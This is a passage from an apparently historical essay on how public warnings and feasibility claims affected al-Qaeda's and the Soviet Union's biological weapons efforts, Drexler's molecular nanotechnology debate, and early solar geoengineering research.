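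In August 1945 the Red Army overran the headquarters of Ishii's Unit 731 in Manchuria and captured some of its scientists and doctors. Zilinskas thinks their interrogations gave Soviet leaders an idea of how powerful biological weapons could be, and that this was one reason they expanded their own programme.

### The memorandum from Kabul

The evidence about al-Qaeda is much better. After the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, Alan Cullison of the *Wall Street Journal* bought two computers in Kabul from a man who said they came from the office of Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. The Taipei Times (2002) reported that an American intelligence official had confirmed that al-Qaeda had apparently used one of them. That computer held a message to Atef from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, dated 15 April 1999. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax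 Program* reproduces part of it.

Zawahiri had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. These weapons were extremely dangerous, he wrote, yet "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had kept saying how worried it was that people could make them without much trouble from materials that were not hard to get. He was describing an attention hazard, but the warnings also contained a claim about feasibility and cost.

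This was a private message between two people planning a programme, and Zawahiri had no obvious reason to mislead Atef about where the idea came from. But he wanted Atef's support, and citing the enemy's fear could help him get it. Al-Qaeda's interest may also have had other sources. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced it to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Bin Laden had called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998. In a manuscript described in Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda’s WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan*, a purported member of al-Qaeda's leadership council wrote that the group at first valued such weapons as a deterrent. Zawahiri's message doesn't rule out any of these explanations, and American warnings may have persuaded him that an existing ambition was practical.

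American officials had been saying what he described. In November 1997 the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half its population. A Pentagon advisory board wrote that year that chemical and biological weapons were "relatively easy to obtain" and did not require large or expensive facilities. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, called biological weapons "so potent and so cheap". Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, collected these statements and argued that the exaggerated ones had "induced interest in BW in the wrong audiences".

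Leitenberg identifies Cohen's broadcast as the warning that Zawahiri had in mind, but his only source is a personal communication. The Combating Terrorism Center article qualifies the same identification with "possibly" and repeats an allegation that a photograph of Cohen with the sugar was found in Afghanistan. The link between American warnings and Zawahiri's interest is well supported in general, but not for this particular broadcast.

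Books had an influence too. Zawahiri asked Atef to find him more reading, including *Peace or Pestilence*, a 1949 book by Theodor Rosebury, an American bacteriologist who had worked on the wartime programme and wanted to warn the public about biological weapons. Leitenberg suspects that the book Zawahiri had just finished was a volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In the early 1970s, SIPRI had defended publishing its study by arguing that secrecy mostly keeps the public ignorant, because "Governments find things out for themselves." That argument is reasonable for governments, but it does not cover a small group that has few scientists and might never have considered the subject.

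The programme began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Zawahiri had already told Atef that the fastest, safest and cheapest course was to find a specialist, which suggests he didn't expect the work to be simple. After several months he dismissed the early results as "wasted effort and money". The group recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, who failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained of a lack of money. Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, had a bachelor's degree and worked near Kandahar for some months until the American invasion ended the project.

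Experts disagree about how far al-Qaeda got. In 2005 the presidential WMD Commission concluded that the programme was more advanced than intelligence analysts had believed. It mentioned reports that al-Qaeda had isolated cultures of an unnamed agent, but questioned whether those reports were reliable. Leitenberg doubts that they add anything to the captured documents, which show no such success. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer, called the anthrax project sophisticated in a Belfer Center report and said that Zawahiri ran it personally. But according to the Deccan Herald, he believed that the group had a laboratory and a suitable strain, and apparently no usable weapon.

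The warnings drew al-Qaeda's attention to biological weapons, and it started a small programme, which failed. The failure is less reassuring because the invasion of Afghanistan cut the programme short. But Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and several undisturbed years, and its attempts at biological weapons also failed. Officials had greatly overstated how easily a terrorist group could make such weapons. Their exaggeration made the weapons more attractive and may also have led al-Qaeda to think that a few thousand dollars would be enough.

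### Planted reports of success

During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies deliberately gave the Soviet Union false reports about American weapons research. The journalist David Wise described one operation in *Cassidy's Run* (2000). Joseph Cassidy, an army sergeant who pretended to spy for the Soviets, passed them documents about a supposed breakthrough in nerve gas. American chemists had failed to make the substance usable, and the planners hoped Soviet chemists would waste years on it.

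President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ended the American offensive programme. In another operation, sources including Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the Americans, then told Moscow that the programme continued in secret. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) asks in its standfirst whether American intelligence was "a little too clever".

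Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst, also found a possible Soviet response, though only as a reference in an archive index. In August 1967 the Soviet leadership issued a top-secret decree that reviewed evidence of an extensive and successful American chemical and biological programme and called for corresponding preparations. The United States did have an offensive programme in 1967, so accurate intelligence could have prompted the same decree.

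The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a 2012 book in which Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the biological deception "a horrendous mistake". They think it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) adds that Soviet officials seem to have at least increased production of one weapon.

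It is harder to argue that the deception caused the main Soviet expansion. The programme was already four decades old. The leadership approved a huge enlargement at the end of 1971, according to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Zilinskas attributes the decision mainly to Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the existing programme, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist who advised the Politburo.

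Ovchinnikov wanted to rescue Soviet biology. For decades the state had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and suppressed genetics, and Soviet laboratories had fallen far behind those in the West. Ovchinnikov is credited with saying that the party would not fund ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal, but several former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that he had little personal interest in weapons and used them to gain influence and funding. He argued that the Americans would probably use genetic engineering to make new weapons and that the Soviet Union had to keep up. His claim that such weapons were feasible brought prestige and money to a field that had been dangerous to work in under Stalin.

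Soviet officials had other reasons to distrust Nixon. In 1970 an American army journal printed a speculative article about engineered pathogens. Zilinskas points out that a similar article in the Soviet Union would almost always have signalled official approval, so Soviet readers probably took this one as a sign of American policy. Soviet military intelligence also routinely exaggerated American capabilities, because this helped generals get funding.

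The planted reports therefore probably didn't start the expansion, though they may have made it harder to stop. According to Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the programme, it was producing so little in the late 1960s that the Soviet military command considered closing it. Nixon's decision gave the sceptics a good argument, since the Americans were giving up biological weapons partly because they saw little military use for them. Anyone who believed Polyakov would have dismissed that argument. But the archives remain closed, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not determine why Soviet leaders wanted the programme.

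The Soviet programme succeeded technically. It became the largest and most sophisticated in history and produced several kinds of weapon, although the Soviet Union never used the new ones in the Cold War. In 1979 an accident at a production plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax and killed dozens of people living nearby.

Accurate American publications may have helped Soviet builders more than the deception did. Some of the scientists interviewed for the 2012 book said that Rosebury's post-war writings were the main reason the Soviet government strengthened its programme in the 1950s. These scientists had no access to top-level decisions, so they were probably repeating what colleagues had told them. Leitenberg's 2013 slides for CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, compare Rosebury's role to that of the Smyth report, the official American account of how the atomic bomb was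 made. The evidence about methods is firmer. The United States declassified many documents from its old programme in the 1970s, and the design of one Soviet munition closely resembled a declassified American one. In 2001 the American government began to reclassify such papers, but it could not recall copies that had circulated for decades.

### Treaties and defences

The same warnings helped people who wanted to get rid of these weapons. Zanders argues that the Geneva Protocol made chemical and biological warfare illegitimate and so laid the foundation for later treaties that banned the weapons altogether. In the late 1960s, public concern in the United States led to congressional hearings and a policy review, and SIPRI credits that review with Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. Even if the Protocol inspired Ishii, it also contributed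 to the disposal of the entire American biological arsenal.

These agreements worked best on governments already willing to comply. The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention dropped a ban on research and on-site inspections from the original British draft. The Soviet Union signed the Convention while expanding its weapons programme and violated it from the day it came into force in 1975.

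The American warnings of the 1990s are harder to defend. The government set aside almost $30 billion for protection against biological attack within four years of 2001, but most of this money came after the September attacks and the anthrax letters sent to politicians and journalists that autumn. Leitenberg concluded that al-Qaeda could not have sent the letters, and the FBI later blamed a scientist in the army's biodefence programme. According to the foreword to Leitenberg's study, the spending went ahead with virtually no analysis of the threat. Some earlier preparations were misdirected. The director of the World Trade Center recalled that security experts had told his staff to expect a chemical or biological attack, so he bought protective suits and training for his guards.

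Officials could have warned the public without calling the weapons easy to make. Steven Block, a biophysicist who chaired a Pentagon study of biological weapons in the late 1990s, explained that producing a suitable agent and delivering it were both hard, and that the American and Soviet programmes had spent years on these problems. His account still gave governments good reason to worry about hostile states, but it would have been much less encouraging to Zawahiri, who was struck by the claim that such weapons were simple to produce.

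## Molecular nanotechnology, 1979 to today

Zawahiri took American warnings about biological weapons as encouragement, but the American engineer Eric Drexler's warning about molecular nanotechnology drove people away. From the 1980s, Drexler argued that engineers would be able to build molecule-sized machines that could make almost anything and might also destroy life on Earth. His claim that this was feasible drew students, software millionaires and a future Nobel laureate to the subject, but his warning later helped to make it so disreputable that the American government's nanotechnology programme would not fund research on it.

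### Machines that place molecules

Drexler was an MIT student in the 1970s, mainly interested in space colonies, when he read about the molecular machines that biologists were finding in cells. A ribosome, for example, builds proteins by joining small molecules in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. In an interview with Eisenhart (1992), in *Nanotechnology*, Drexler recalled that he "began to wonder what kinds of things we'll be able to build" once people had tools for making such machines themselves.

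Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random, so they have to choose molecules that will react only in the right places. Drexler proposed using a tiny mechanical arm to carry a reactive molecule to a chosen spot on the object being built, where it would bond. He called this process mechanosynthesis and the device an assembler.

Drexler's first paper on molecular nanotechnology, in 1981, argued that it was feasible. Cells already contain machines that do something similar. Heat makes every molecule jiggle, but in a passage quoted by Freitas and Merkle (2004) in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler pointed out that the jiggling in typical structures is "a modest fraction of interatomic distances", so an arm could still reach the right atom. He also suggested that engineers start by designing new proteins, use them as parts for simple machines, and then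 use those machines to build better ones.

Many scientists then thought that nobody could design a protein, because a long, floppy chain can fold in so many ways. Drexler replied that designers could pick chains that fold reliably, even if they could not yet predict how natural proteins fold. The biochemist Carl Pabo told Toumey (*Apostolic Succession*, 2005) that this argument was a key motivation for his work on the problem. William DeGrado, who designed a protein from scratch in 1988, learned of the paper only after he had started.

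Drexler may have kept quiet about the idea at first. Ed Regis, who wrote a history of the subject, reported in *It's a Small, Small World* (Reason, 1995) that the physical risks had kept Drexler "mum" for three or four years. *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (Keiper, 2003) places the idea in the mid-1970s, which allows for a delay of that length. But the historian Patrick McCray (2012) places Drexler's growing interest in the late 1970s, which leaves a shorter gap. Drexler was also busy writing about asteroid mining and solar sails, and he mentioned no period of silence when he looked back in 2004 on how he had presented the risks. The delay is plausible, but the evidence for it is Regis's account.

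### Grey goo

Drexler brought the idea to the public in 1986 with his book *Engines of Creation*. An assembler would be so small that making anything useful would take a vast number of them, so he proposed that they copy themselves. If each assembler made one copy an hour, one assembler would become about 17 million in a day and 280 trillion in two. In one passage that Keiper describes, assemblers in a vat grow a complete rocket engine in less than a day.

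The same arithmetic makes assemblers dangerous, because one that could feed on natural materials would go on doubling outside the vat until it had consumed everything it could use. Drexler called this the "gray goo problem" and wrote that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents" with such machines. He also explained that sensibly designed assemblers would need specially prepared materials, so they would be harmless if they escaped. In 1990 he compared them to cars, which need petrol and oil and could not accidentally develop the ability to refuel from tree sap. Somebody could still design a destructive replicator on purpose.

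Drexler (2004) later explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that he had included a worst case because he feared people would be too taken with the benefits to think about the risks. He did not want research to stop, because he thought a ban would need policing on a totalitarian scale and the potential for abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies essential. Szilard had reasoned in much the same way when he took his warning to Roosevelt, and Drexler compared his own studies to the calculations on chain reactions that preceded the Manhattan Project.

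The warning led a few people to think about protection. In 1986 Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute, a non-profit meant to prepare society for such technologies. In 1999 it drafted guidelines against building machines that could replicate in the natural environment. Robert Freitas, a researcher who shared Drexler's views, later calculated how fast destructive replicators could spread. In the most extreme case they could consume the biosphere in under three hours, but their heat would alert the authorities at once. Replicators slow enough to avoid notice would need about twenty months, which would leave time to organise a defence. According to Keiper, this was the first serious technical analysis of grey goo, some fourteen years after the book.

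### Admirers and sceptics

Many of the book's admirers were in Silicon Valley. McCray lists the founders of the software companies Autodesk and Lotus among the Foresight Institute's early donors. Peterson thought programmers liked the prospect of controlling atoms as they already controlled bits. In 1992 Drexler testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore. When Gore asked how long it would take, Drexler answered that fifteen years "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications.

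Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and later called it "the trigger event that started my own journey in nanotechnology". He told Regis he was a fan of Drexler, and he gave copies of Drexler's books to Rice's governors while persuading them to invest in the field. In 1985, six years before he read the book, Smalley and his colleagues had discovered a form of carbon whose molecules are hollow balls. That discovery won him a Nobel Prize in 1996, and Toumey goes too far in crediting the book with it.

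Smalley was unusual among leading laboratory scientists. When Toumey asked several of them about Drexler, most said he had not influenced their work. Heinrich Rohrer, who helped invent the scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can image and move single atoms, could not think of any respectable scientist whom Drexler had influenced. But the word "nanotechnology" was useful even to scientists he had not influenced. Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late?*, counted 378 scientific papers with the prefix "nano" in their titles in 1990, 1,677 in 1991 and 23,015 in 2003. They suspect that some scientists were relabelling existing research to attract money. Drexler's claim therefore gave the field a name and a large public audience, but prompted much less of the laboratory work he had called for.

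Other scientists had rejected the idea from early on. Calvin Quate of Stanford, who helped invent another microscope used in the field, told Regis that Drexler was "too far out" to take seriously. The Princeton chemist Kurt Mislow compared the idea to science fiction. A critique in Whole Earth Review (1990) described a "Cult of Nanotechnology" whose members misunderstood how atoms behave. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides said in MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) that enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas had, if anything, fallen as scientists learned more about building at this scale.

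Some of the distaste was for Drexler himself more than for his chemistry. He advised an organisation that freezes people after death in the hope that future medicine will revive them. He did no laboratory research, and at his own institute's 1998 conference he attacked his critics and said "there is no controversy" over who was right. Stan Williams, who ran a research group at Hewlett-Packard, told Toumey that he had put a huge amount of energy into distancing himself from Drexler over about fifteen years. He named his group "Quantum Science Research" to avoid the word "nanotechnology". Williams's caution is an example of Bostrom's signalling hazard.

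### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which would coordinate research across several federal agencies. Congress initially gave it $422 million, and annual spending reached $961 million by 2004. Its planners largely ignored Drexler, according to McCray, but their promises sounded like his. A brochure for the public raised the prospect of "unprecedented control over the material world".

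Three months after the announcement, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He warned that robots, engineered organisms and "nanobots" (robots on the scale of molecules) were more dangerous than earlier technologies because they could copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control". Drexler had thought people could manage this danger, but Joy disagreed and called on scientists to give up the research.

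Joy had helped build the computer industry, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. Mentions of nanotechnology in the popular press rose from 183 in 1999 to more than 1,750 in 2003, according to Bennett and Sarewitz. In 2002 Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a bestselling novel about a nanotechnology catastrophe.

The essay put supporters of the new programme in a difficult position, because if runaway replication was possible, Joy had a reasonable case for stopping some of their research. Bennett and Sarewitz summarise what they think happened next: "Because relinquishment is unthinkable, self-replication must be deemed impossible." They admit that they are speculating about motives.

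Congress's handling of the question is better documented. A draft of the 2003 law that expanded nanotechnology funding called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing, as Drexler now called his proposal, had technical merit and, if so, for a timetable and research agenda. The final law required a study only of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves into structures. As The New Atlantis pointed out in 2004, chemists had already achieved this, so the study could not settle anything. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, had admitted to a reporter that the group approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed. The group's president, Mark Modzelewski, said in a comment reprinted by Nanotechnology Now that neither the "legitimate scientific community" nor Congress wanted to play with "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

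Drexler (2006) wrote in *Engines of Creation 2.0* that molecular manufacturing became taboo in the United States for a decade, and that the programme's organisers took care to "spend not one dime" on it. He also complained, in remarks reported by the Foresight Institute, that young researchers heard it would "threaten their careers".

His supporters sometimes say that chemists and materials scientists hijacked a programme that Congress had meant for his ideas. The claim has some basis, since one congressman welcomed the 2003 law by speaking of a move "to an age of self-replication". But Richard Jones, a British physicist who has written a book on the subject, called the story "hugely misleading" in a 2009 reply to The New Atlantis. Federal agencies were already spending $116 million a year on nanotechnology in 1997, so a large part of the new money went to fields that predated the programme.

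### Fingers, enzymes and a missing chemistry

In 1999 Smalley told a congressional subcommittee that Drexler's version of nanotechnology would "always remain a fantasy". He set out two objections to it in *Scientific American* in September 2001.

In his "fat fingers" objection, Smalley argued that an assembler would have to hold all of the atoms that move at once in a chemical reaction to control the result. That would take many tiny fingers, and because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, there would not be room for enough of them. The "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom would bond to the finger that held it, which could then not let go. In a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, Smalley wrote that "to put every atom in its place" would require "magic fingers".

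Drexler had partly invited this reading by describing his method as "putting every atom in its place". But Smalley may also have been thinking of his own plan from the mid-1990s, when he hoped to turn thin tubes of carbon into "nanofingers" and use two of them like chopsticks to pick things up.

Drexler answered in an open letter in April 2003. Baum (2003) introduced it and three further letters in *Nanotechnology*, which appeared that December in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler agreed that such fingers were impossible but wrote that his assemblers "neither have nor need" them. They would hold a whole reactive molecule, and its atoms would stay together because they were already bonded. Enzymes and ribosomes carry out precise chemistry this way without fingers.

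Smalley replied that larger building blocks would make things worse, because each one contains more atoms that could go astray. He accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he thought this left Drexler with two bad choices. Enzymes work in water, so an assembler that used them could not make anything unstable in water. Living things make wood and bone but never a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. An assembler that worked without water would need an entire field of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries". He ended by asking Drexler to explain this new chemistry.

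Drexler chose the dry option, a desktop-sized factory in which conveyors and arms would bring molecules together, with no enzymes, cells or roaming nanobots. In a liquid, molecules bump into one another at random and often react in the wrong place. A machine could prevent most of these mistakes by keeping reactive molecules apart until it had lined them up. Other chemical groups, fixed close to the reaction, could do some of what water does around an enzyme. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, engineers would change the positions or the ingredients, or make something else. He expected them to start with simple machines that worked in liquid and use those to build the dry ones.

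Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but objected that "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want", because the surrounding atoms all have to move in a particular way and an arm can push in only a few directions. He compared this to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by shoving them together. He suspected that an arm could reliably perform only "a very, very short list" of reactions, and that doing better would take something very like an enzyme, with a liquid around it.

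In his last paragraphs, Smalley told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently read thirty essays by Houston schoolchildren. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them.

Drexler was right that the fingers did not appear in his technical proposals. Smalley's point about the short list of reactions was stronger. Drexler could describe on paper a reaction in which a tool adds carbon to a surface, and he gave general reasons to expect many more, but he had no experiments. Only laboratory work could show how long the list was. The idea was therefore unproven, but Smalley said it could not work. He also took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a sign that Drexler privately agreed with him, which does not follow.

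Jones raised a different objection to Drexler's argument that if structures built with atomic precision were infeasible, then so was life. The machines in cells operate on different principles from large ones, because physics in water at that scale is so unlike everyday experience. The success of cellular machines shows that molecular machines can work, but it is much weaker evidence that microscopic gears and conveyor belts would.

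### Were the denials sincere?

In his open letter, Drexler accused Smalley of trying to calm the public "through false claims of impossibility" because Smalley feared for research funding. The next year Drexler wrote more generally of "false scientific denials". His words could simply mean that the critics were wrong and had a motive to be, since he didn't say that they privately believed assemblers were feasible.

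They had a motive. Smalley had campaigned for a national programme, and he himself wrote that "this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology. The trade group's lobbying is also suspicious, because people sure that an idea was impossible might have welcomed a study to prove it. But the group may have worried that any official study would produce more headlines about nanobots, whatever it concluded.

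Other evidence also suggests that the critics were sincere. Quate, Mislow and others had dismissed the idea years before the national programme existed. Smalley called it a fantasy the year before Joy's essay appeared. In the mid-1990s he had promoted Drexler's books and a national research effort, so his wish for funding cannot by itself explain why he changed his mind. His objections also concerned chemical reactions, which he knew well. Nobody has produced a letter or memorandum in which he or any other prominent critic admitted to believing in assemblers.

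The critics probably thought Drexler was wrong, and their interest in funding probably made them sound more certain than they had reason to be. Drexler's 2006 account is fairly similar. He wrote that researchers who worked on particles and coatings saw his technical work and the popular stories as "a single blob of inflammatory ideas". Calling all of it nonsense was convenient and became the consensus. An official who wanted to know whether the danger was real would have been misled even if every critic was honest.

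### The 2006 review and after

Congress had also ordered the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the national programme. Its committee questioned experts on molecular manufacturing and examined Drexler's 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*. Drexler reported that the committee found his analysis consistent with accepted science, and The New Atlantis considered his summary fair. But the committee concluded that features such as error rates and speed could be "calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and it recommended funding experiments.

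This finding supported neither Smalley's claim of impossibility nor Drexler's confidence. Drexler welcomed it as the first informed judgement in twenty years. At the end of 2009, however, The New Atlantis reported that the national programme had not funded any of his kind of nanotechnology, including the exploratory experiments the committee had called for.

By then Drexler had come to regret the phrase "grey goo". In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in a paper that factories made of fixed parts would be simpler and more efficient than self-replicating assemblers, so nobody would have an ordinary reason to build anything like a runaway replicator. He still held that physical law does not forbid one. He thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits without the risks, but he wished he had picked a duller name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication".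 He also wished he had described a desktop machine with a fan and small rubber feet much earlier, because it is hard to imagine one swarming. The image of grey goo had distracted people from his greater worry, which was what competing states might deliberately do with the technology.

Drexler's 2013 book *Radical Abundance* leaves out the most exciting applications of molecular nanotechnology. An article discussed in Foresight Institute's *A bird’s-eye view of half a century of nanotechnology* suggests that he left them out because of his years of fighting with Smalley and others.

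If Drexler was right about feasibility, the stigma may have delayed a dangerous technology, though it also discouraged research on controlling it. But American stigma can't be the main reason that nobody is known to have built a general-purpose assembler. Jones estimated in 2009 that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research took place in the United States, and said the dispute was irrelevant in China, Korea and Japan. He added that attempts to perform chemical reactions with a scanning tunnelling microscope had proved harder and less useful than expected. This fits Smalley's short list better than the fifteen years Drexler had mentioned to Gore.

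Scientists have made far more progress with proteins, which Drexler proposed in 1981 as a starting point. In 2024 the biochemist David Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. These proteins fold and work in water, as Smalley said such chemistry must. Drexler had always expected the first molecular machines to work in water too.

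## Solar geoengineering, 1974 to today

Solar geoengineering means deliberately reflecting sunlight back into space to cool the planet. Climate scientists have seldom said that it could never work, as Drexler's critics said of his machines. Volcanic eruptions had made it fairly clear that one method would lower temperatures, but for about thirty years few researchers would study it or discuss it in public. Many feared that governments would treat it as a substitute for cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

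### A human volcano

Researchers have studied stratospheric aerosol injection more than any other method. Aircraft or balloons would carry sulphur to a height of about 20 kilometres, where it would form tiny sulphate particles that reflect a little of the incoming sunlight. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991 had the same effect, and the Earth's average surface temperature was 0.5°C lower the next year. Sulphate particles stay in the stratosphere for one to two years, while those from chimneys fall out of the lower air in about a week. An amount of sulphur equal to a small fraction of what industry already emits could therefore have a large effect if released in the stratosphere.

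Sunlight and greenhouse gases heat the planet in different places and seasons, so the cooling would not cancel the warming evenly. Rainfall could shift in ways that harm some countries. Monbiot (2006), in *No Quick Fix*, pointed to research linking sulphate pollution from Europe and North America to the droughts that devastated the Sahel in the 1970s and 1980s. Ending an injection programme suddenly would also be dangerous, because carbon dioxide stays in the air far longer than the particles do, and the warming they had offset would return within a few years. The climate scientist Michael MacCracken (2006), in *Geoengineering*, estimated that offsetting a single year's carbon dioxide emissions would take a commitment of roughly 200 years.

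### An open secret

The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko proposed in 1974 that aircraft could burn sulphur in the stratosphere if the world became too warm. President Johnson's scientific advisers had already suggested spreading reflective particles over the oceans in 1965. In 1983 the Environmental Protection Agency considered putting sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere and judged it too uncertain. The National Academy of Sciences devoted a section of a 1992 report to geoengineering and argued that it might be cheaper and easier to coordinate than cutting emissions. The political scientist Ina Möller recounts some of this American history in SRM360's *Different Takes*, a set of reflections by researchers in the field.

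Anyone could read about the idea, but working on it was awkward. The geochemist Wally Broecker called deliberate climate modification "one of the few subjects considered taboo in the realm of scientific inquiry", according to the journalist Dianne Dumanoski. The physicist David Keith opened one talk by forgiving listeners who thought that someone had "let the lunatics out of the asylum". The idea's best-known public champion in the 1990s was Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb designer who had helped Szilard argue for secrecy in 1939. By then he was estranged from much of the scientific community. *Geo-engineering in vogue* (2006), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, gives this as a reason his colleagues didn't take the proposal seriously.

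Disapproval of geoengineering, as well as stigma, kept scientists quiet about it. In *Some Doubts about the Ethics of Intentionally Manipulating the Climate System*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2010) describes a wide consensus over those decades that manipulating the climate would be a bad idea. A scientist who sincerely held that view had little reason to spend years on the subject.

MacCracken describes a more strategic reason. In 2001 the Bush administration included geoengineering in a new climate technology programme, and officials held a meeting and drafted a report. Someone then argued against continuing because, if a cheap way to cool the planet existed, economic analysis would seem to favour giving up on emissions cuts. MacCracken calls this argument powerful, and he compared giving up the cuts to cancelling fire insurance because the fire station is next door. After this objection,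 people argued for the research only as a backstop in case warming turned out worse than expected.

A researcher who kept quiet for this reason had an unusual motive for strategic silence. Szilard had wanted to stop people building a bomb, but climate scientists were less worried that somebody would build a fleet of sulphur-carrying aircraft than that governments would stop replacing coal plants. They feared that a reassuring story would lead governments to cut emissions less, whereas Smalley had feared that frightening stories would lose nanotechnology its funding.

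### Crutzen's essay

Paul Crutzen, a Dutch chemist who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on the ozone layer, told Nature News that until about 2004 he had doubted that climate engineering was a good option. He said "desperation" over the lack of action on emissions had changed his mind (Stafford 2006, *Should we flood the air with sulfur?*). He was also troubled that cleaning up sulphate pollution would save lives but heat the planet. The pollution contributes to hundreds of thousands of early deaths a year, but it also reflects sunlight and hides part of the warming.

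In *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections*, Crutzen (2006) suggested that a much smaller amount of sulphur in the stratosphere could replace the cooling lost as sulphur pollution at ground level is cleaned up. He based his estimate on the Pinatubo eruption. Six months afterwards, about 6 million tonnes of its sulphur remained in the stratosphere and reduced the energy reaching the Earth by 4.5 watts per square metre, or 0.75 watts for each million tonnes. He estimated that pollution was masking 1.4 watts per square metre of warming, so replacing its cooling would take 1.4 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.9 million tonnes. Offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 4 watts, would take 5.3 million. Keeping the 1.9 million tonnes aloft would require injecting one to two million tonnes a year, at a cost of $25 billion to $50 billion, compared with world military spending of close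 to $1,000 billion at the time.

This feasibility claim included a cost estimate, and Crutzen added warnings to it. He expected some damage to the ozone layer, though less than Pinatubo had done. He wrote that nobody should use the possibility to justify weak climate policies. He also wrote that it would be best if emissions fell so far that the scheme was never needed, but that this "looks like a pious wish". Still, he argued that research on the scheme "should not be tabooed", and he recommended computer models followed by small tests in the atmosphere.

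*Remembering Paul Crutzen* (Lawrence 2021) describes a tremendous backlash from colleagues who read a draft. Mark Lawrence, a former student of Crutzen's, was one of several people who helped him revise it. The critics feared that the discussion would distract from cutting carbon dioxide. Crutzen shared this worry and rewrote the essay many times, but he published it anyway. Connor (2006) reported in *The Independent* that some scientists opposed publishing it in a scientific journal because it might encourage people to treat the symptoms of climate change instead of the causes.

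*Climatic Change* printed the essay in August 2006 with six critical commentaries. The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt wrote on RealClimate that the editors took this unusual step because people who opposed emissions cuts for other reasons often seized on such schemes. He still thought the ideas deserved a fair hearing, since they kept returning and a cheaper solution, or even a way to buy time, would be worth having. In his commentary, MacCracken called research "a prudent option" but asked for a much larger effort on clean energy. Printing the objections beside the claim was a sensible compromise. Readers who wanted an excuse not to cut emissions could still quote Crutzen and ignore the commentaries, but suppressing the essay would not have kept the idea from them, because it was already in the 1992 report.

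The commentaries also corrected Crutzen's claim that being able to stop the injections at short notice if something went wrong was an advantage. That is true in the first few years, but stopping after several decades of rising emissions would cause the abrupt warming that MacCracken and Schmidt warned about.

### How much did the Nobel Prize matter?

Before the essay, the scientific literature was tiny. Ben Kravitz, who later coordinated an international comparison of geoengineering models, says he read every published paper on the subject when he entered the field in 2007, and that it took "a couple of days". Govindasamy Bala, who published the first climate model study of the idea with Ken Caldeira in 2000, says the number of papers "went through the roof" after 2006. Both accounts appear in SRM360's collection. By 2009 the Royal Society had published a full assessment, and large national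 funding programmes followed.

Several observers credit Crutzen's reputation for this. Schmidt said in July 2006 that "the fact that Crutzen is talking about the idea gives it legitimacy". Stephen Schneider, the editor of *Climatic Change*, remarked that in Crutzen "the messenger was the message", according to UC San Diego's *Geoengineering Plans Must Account for Ecosystem Impacts*. Teller had offered much the same technology nine years earlier with little effect, but the two men had very different records. Declan Fahy's study of Crutzen's public life shows that Crutzen had been warning about damage to the stratosphere since 1972, when he argued that large fleets of supersonic aircraft should not fly until scientists understood what their exhaust would do to the ozone layer. That history made him hard to mistake for an enthusiast of technical fixes, and at 72 he had little career left to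 lose.

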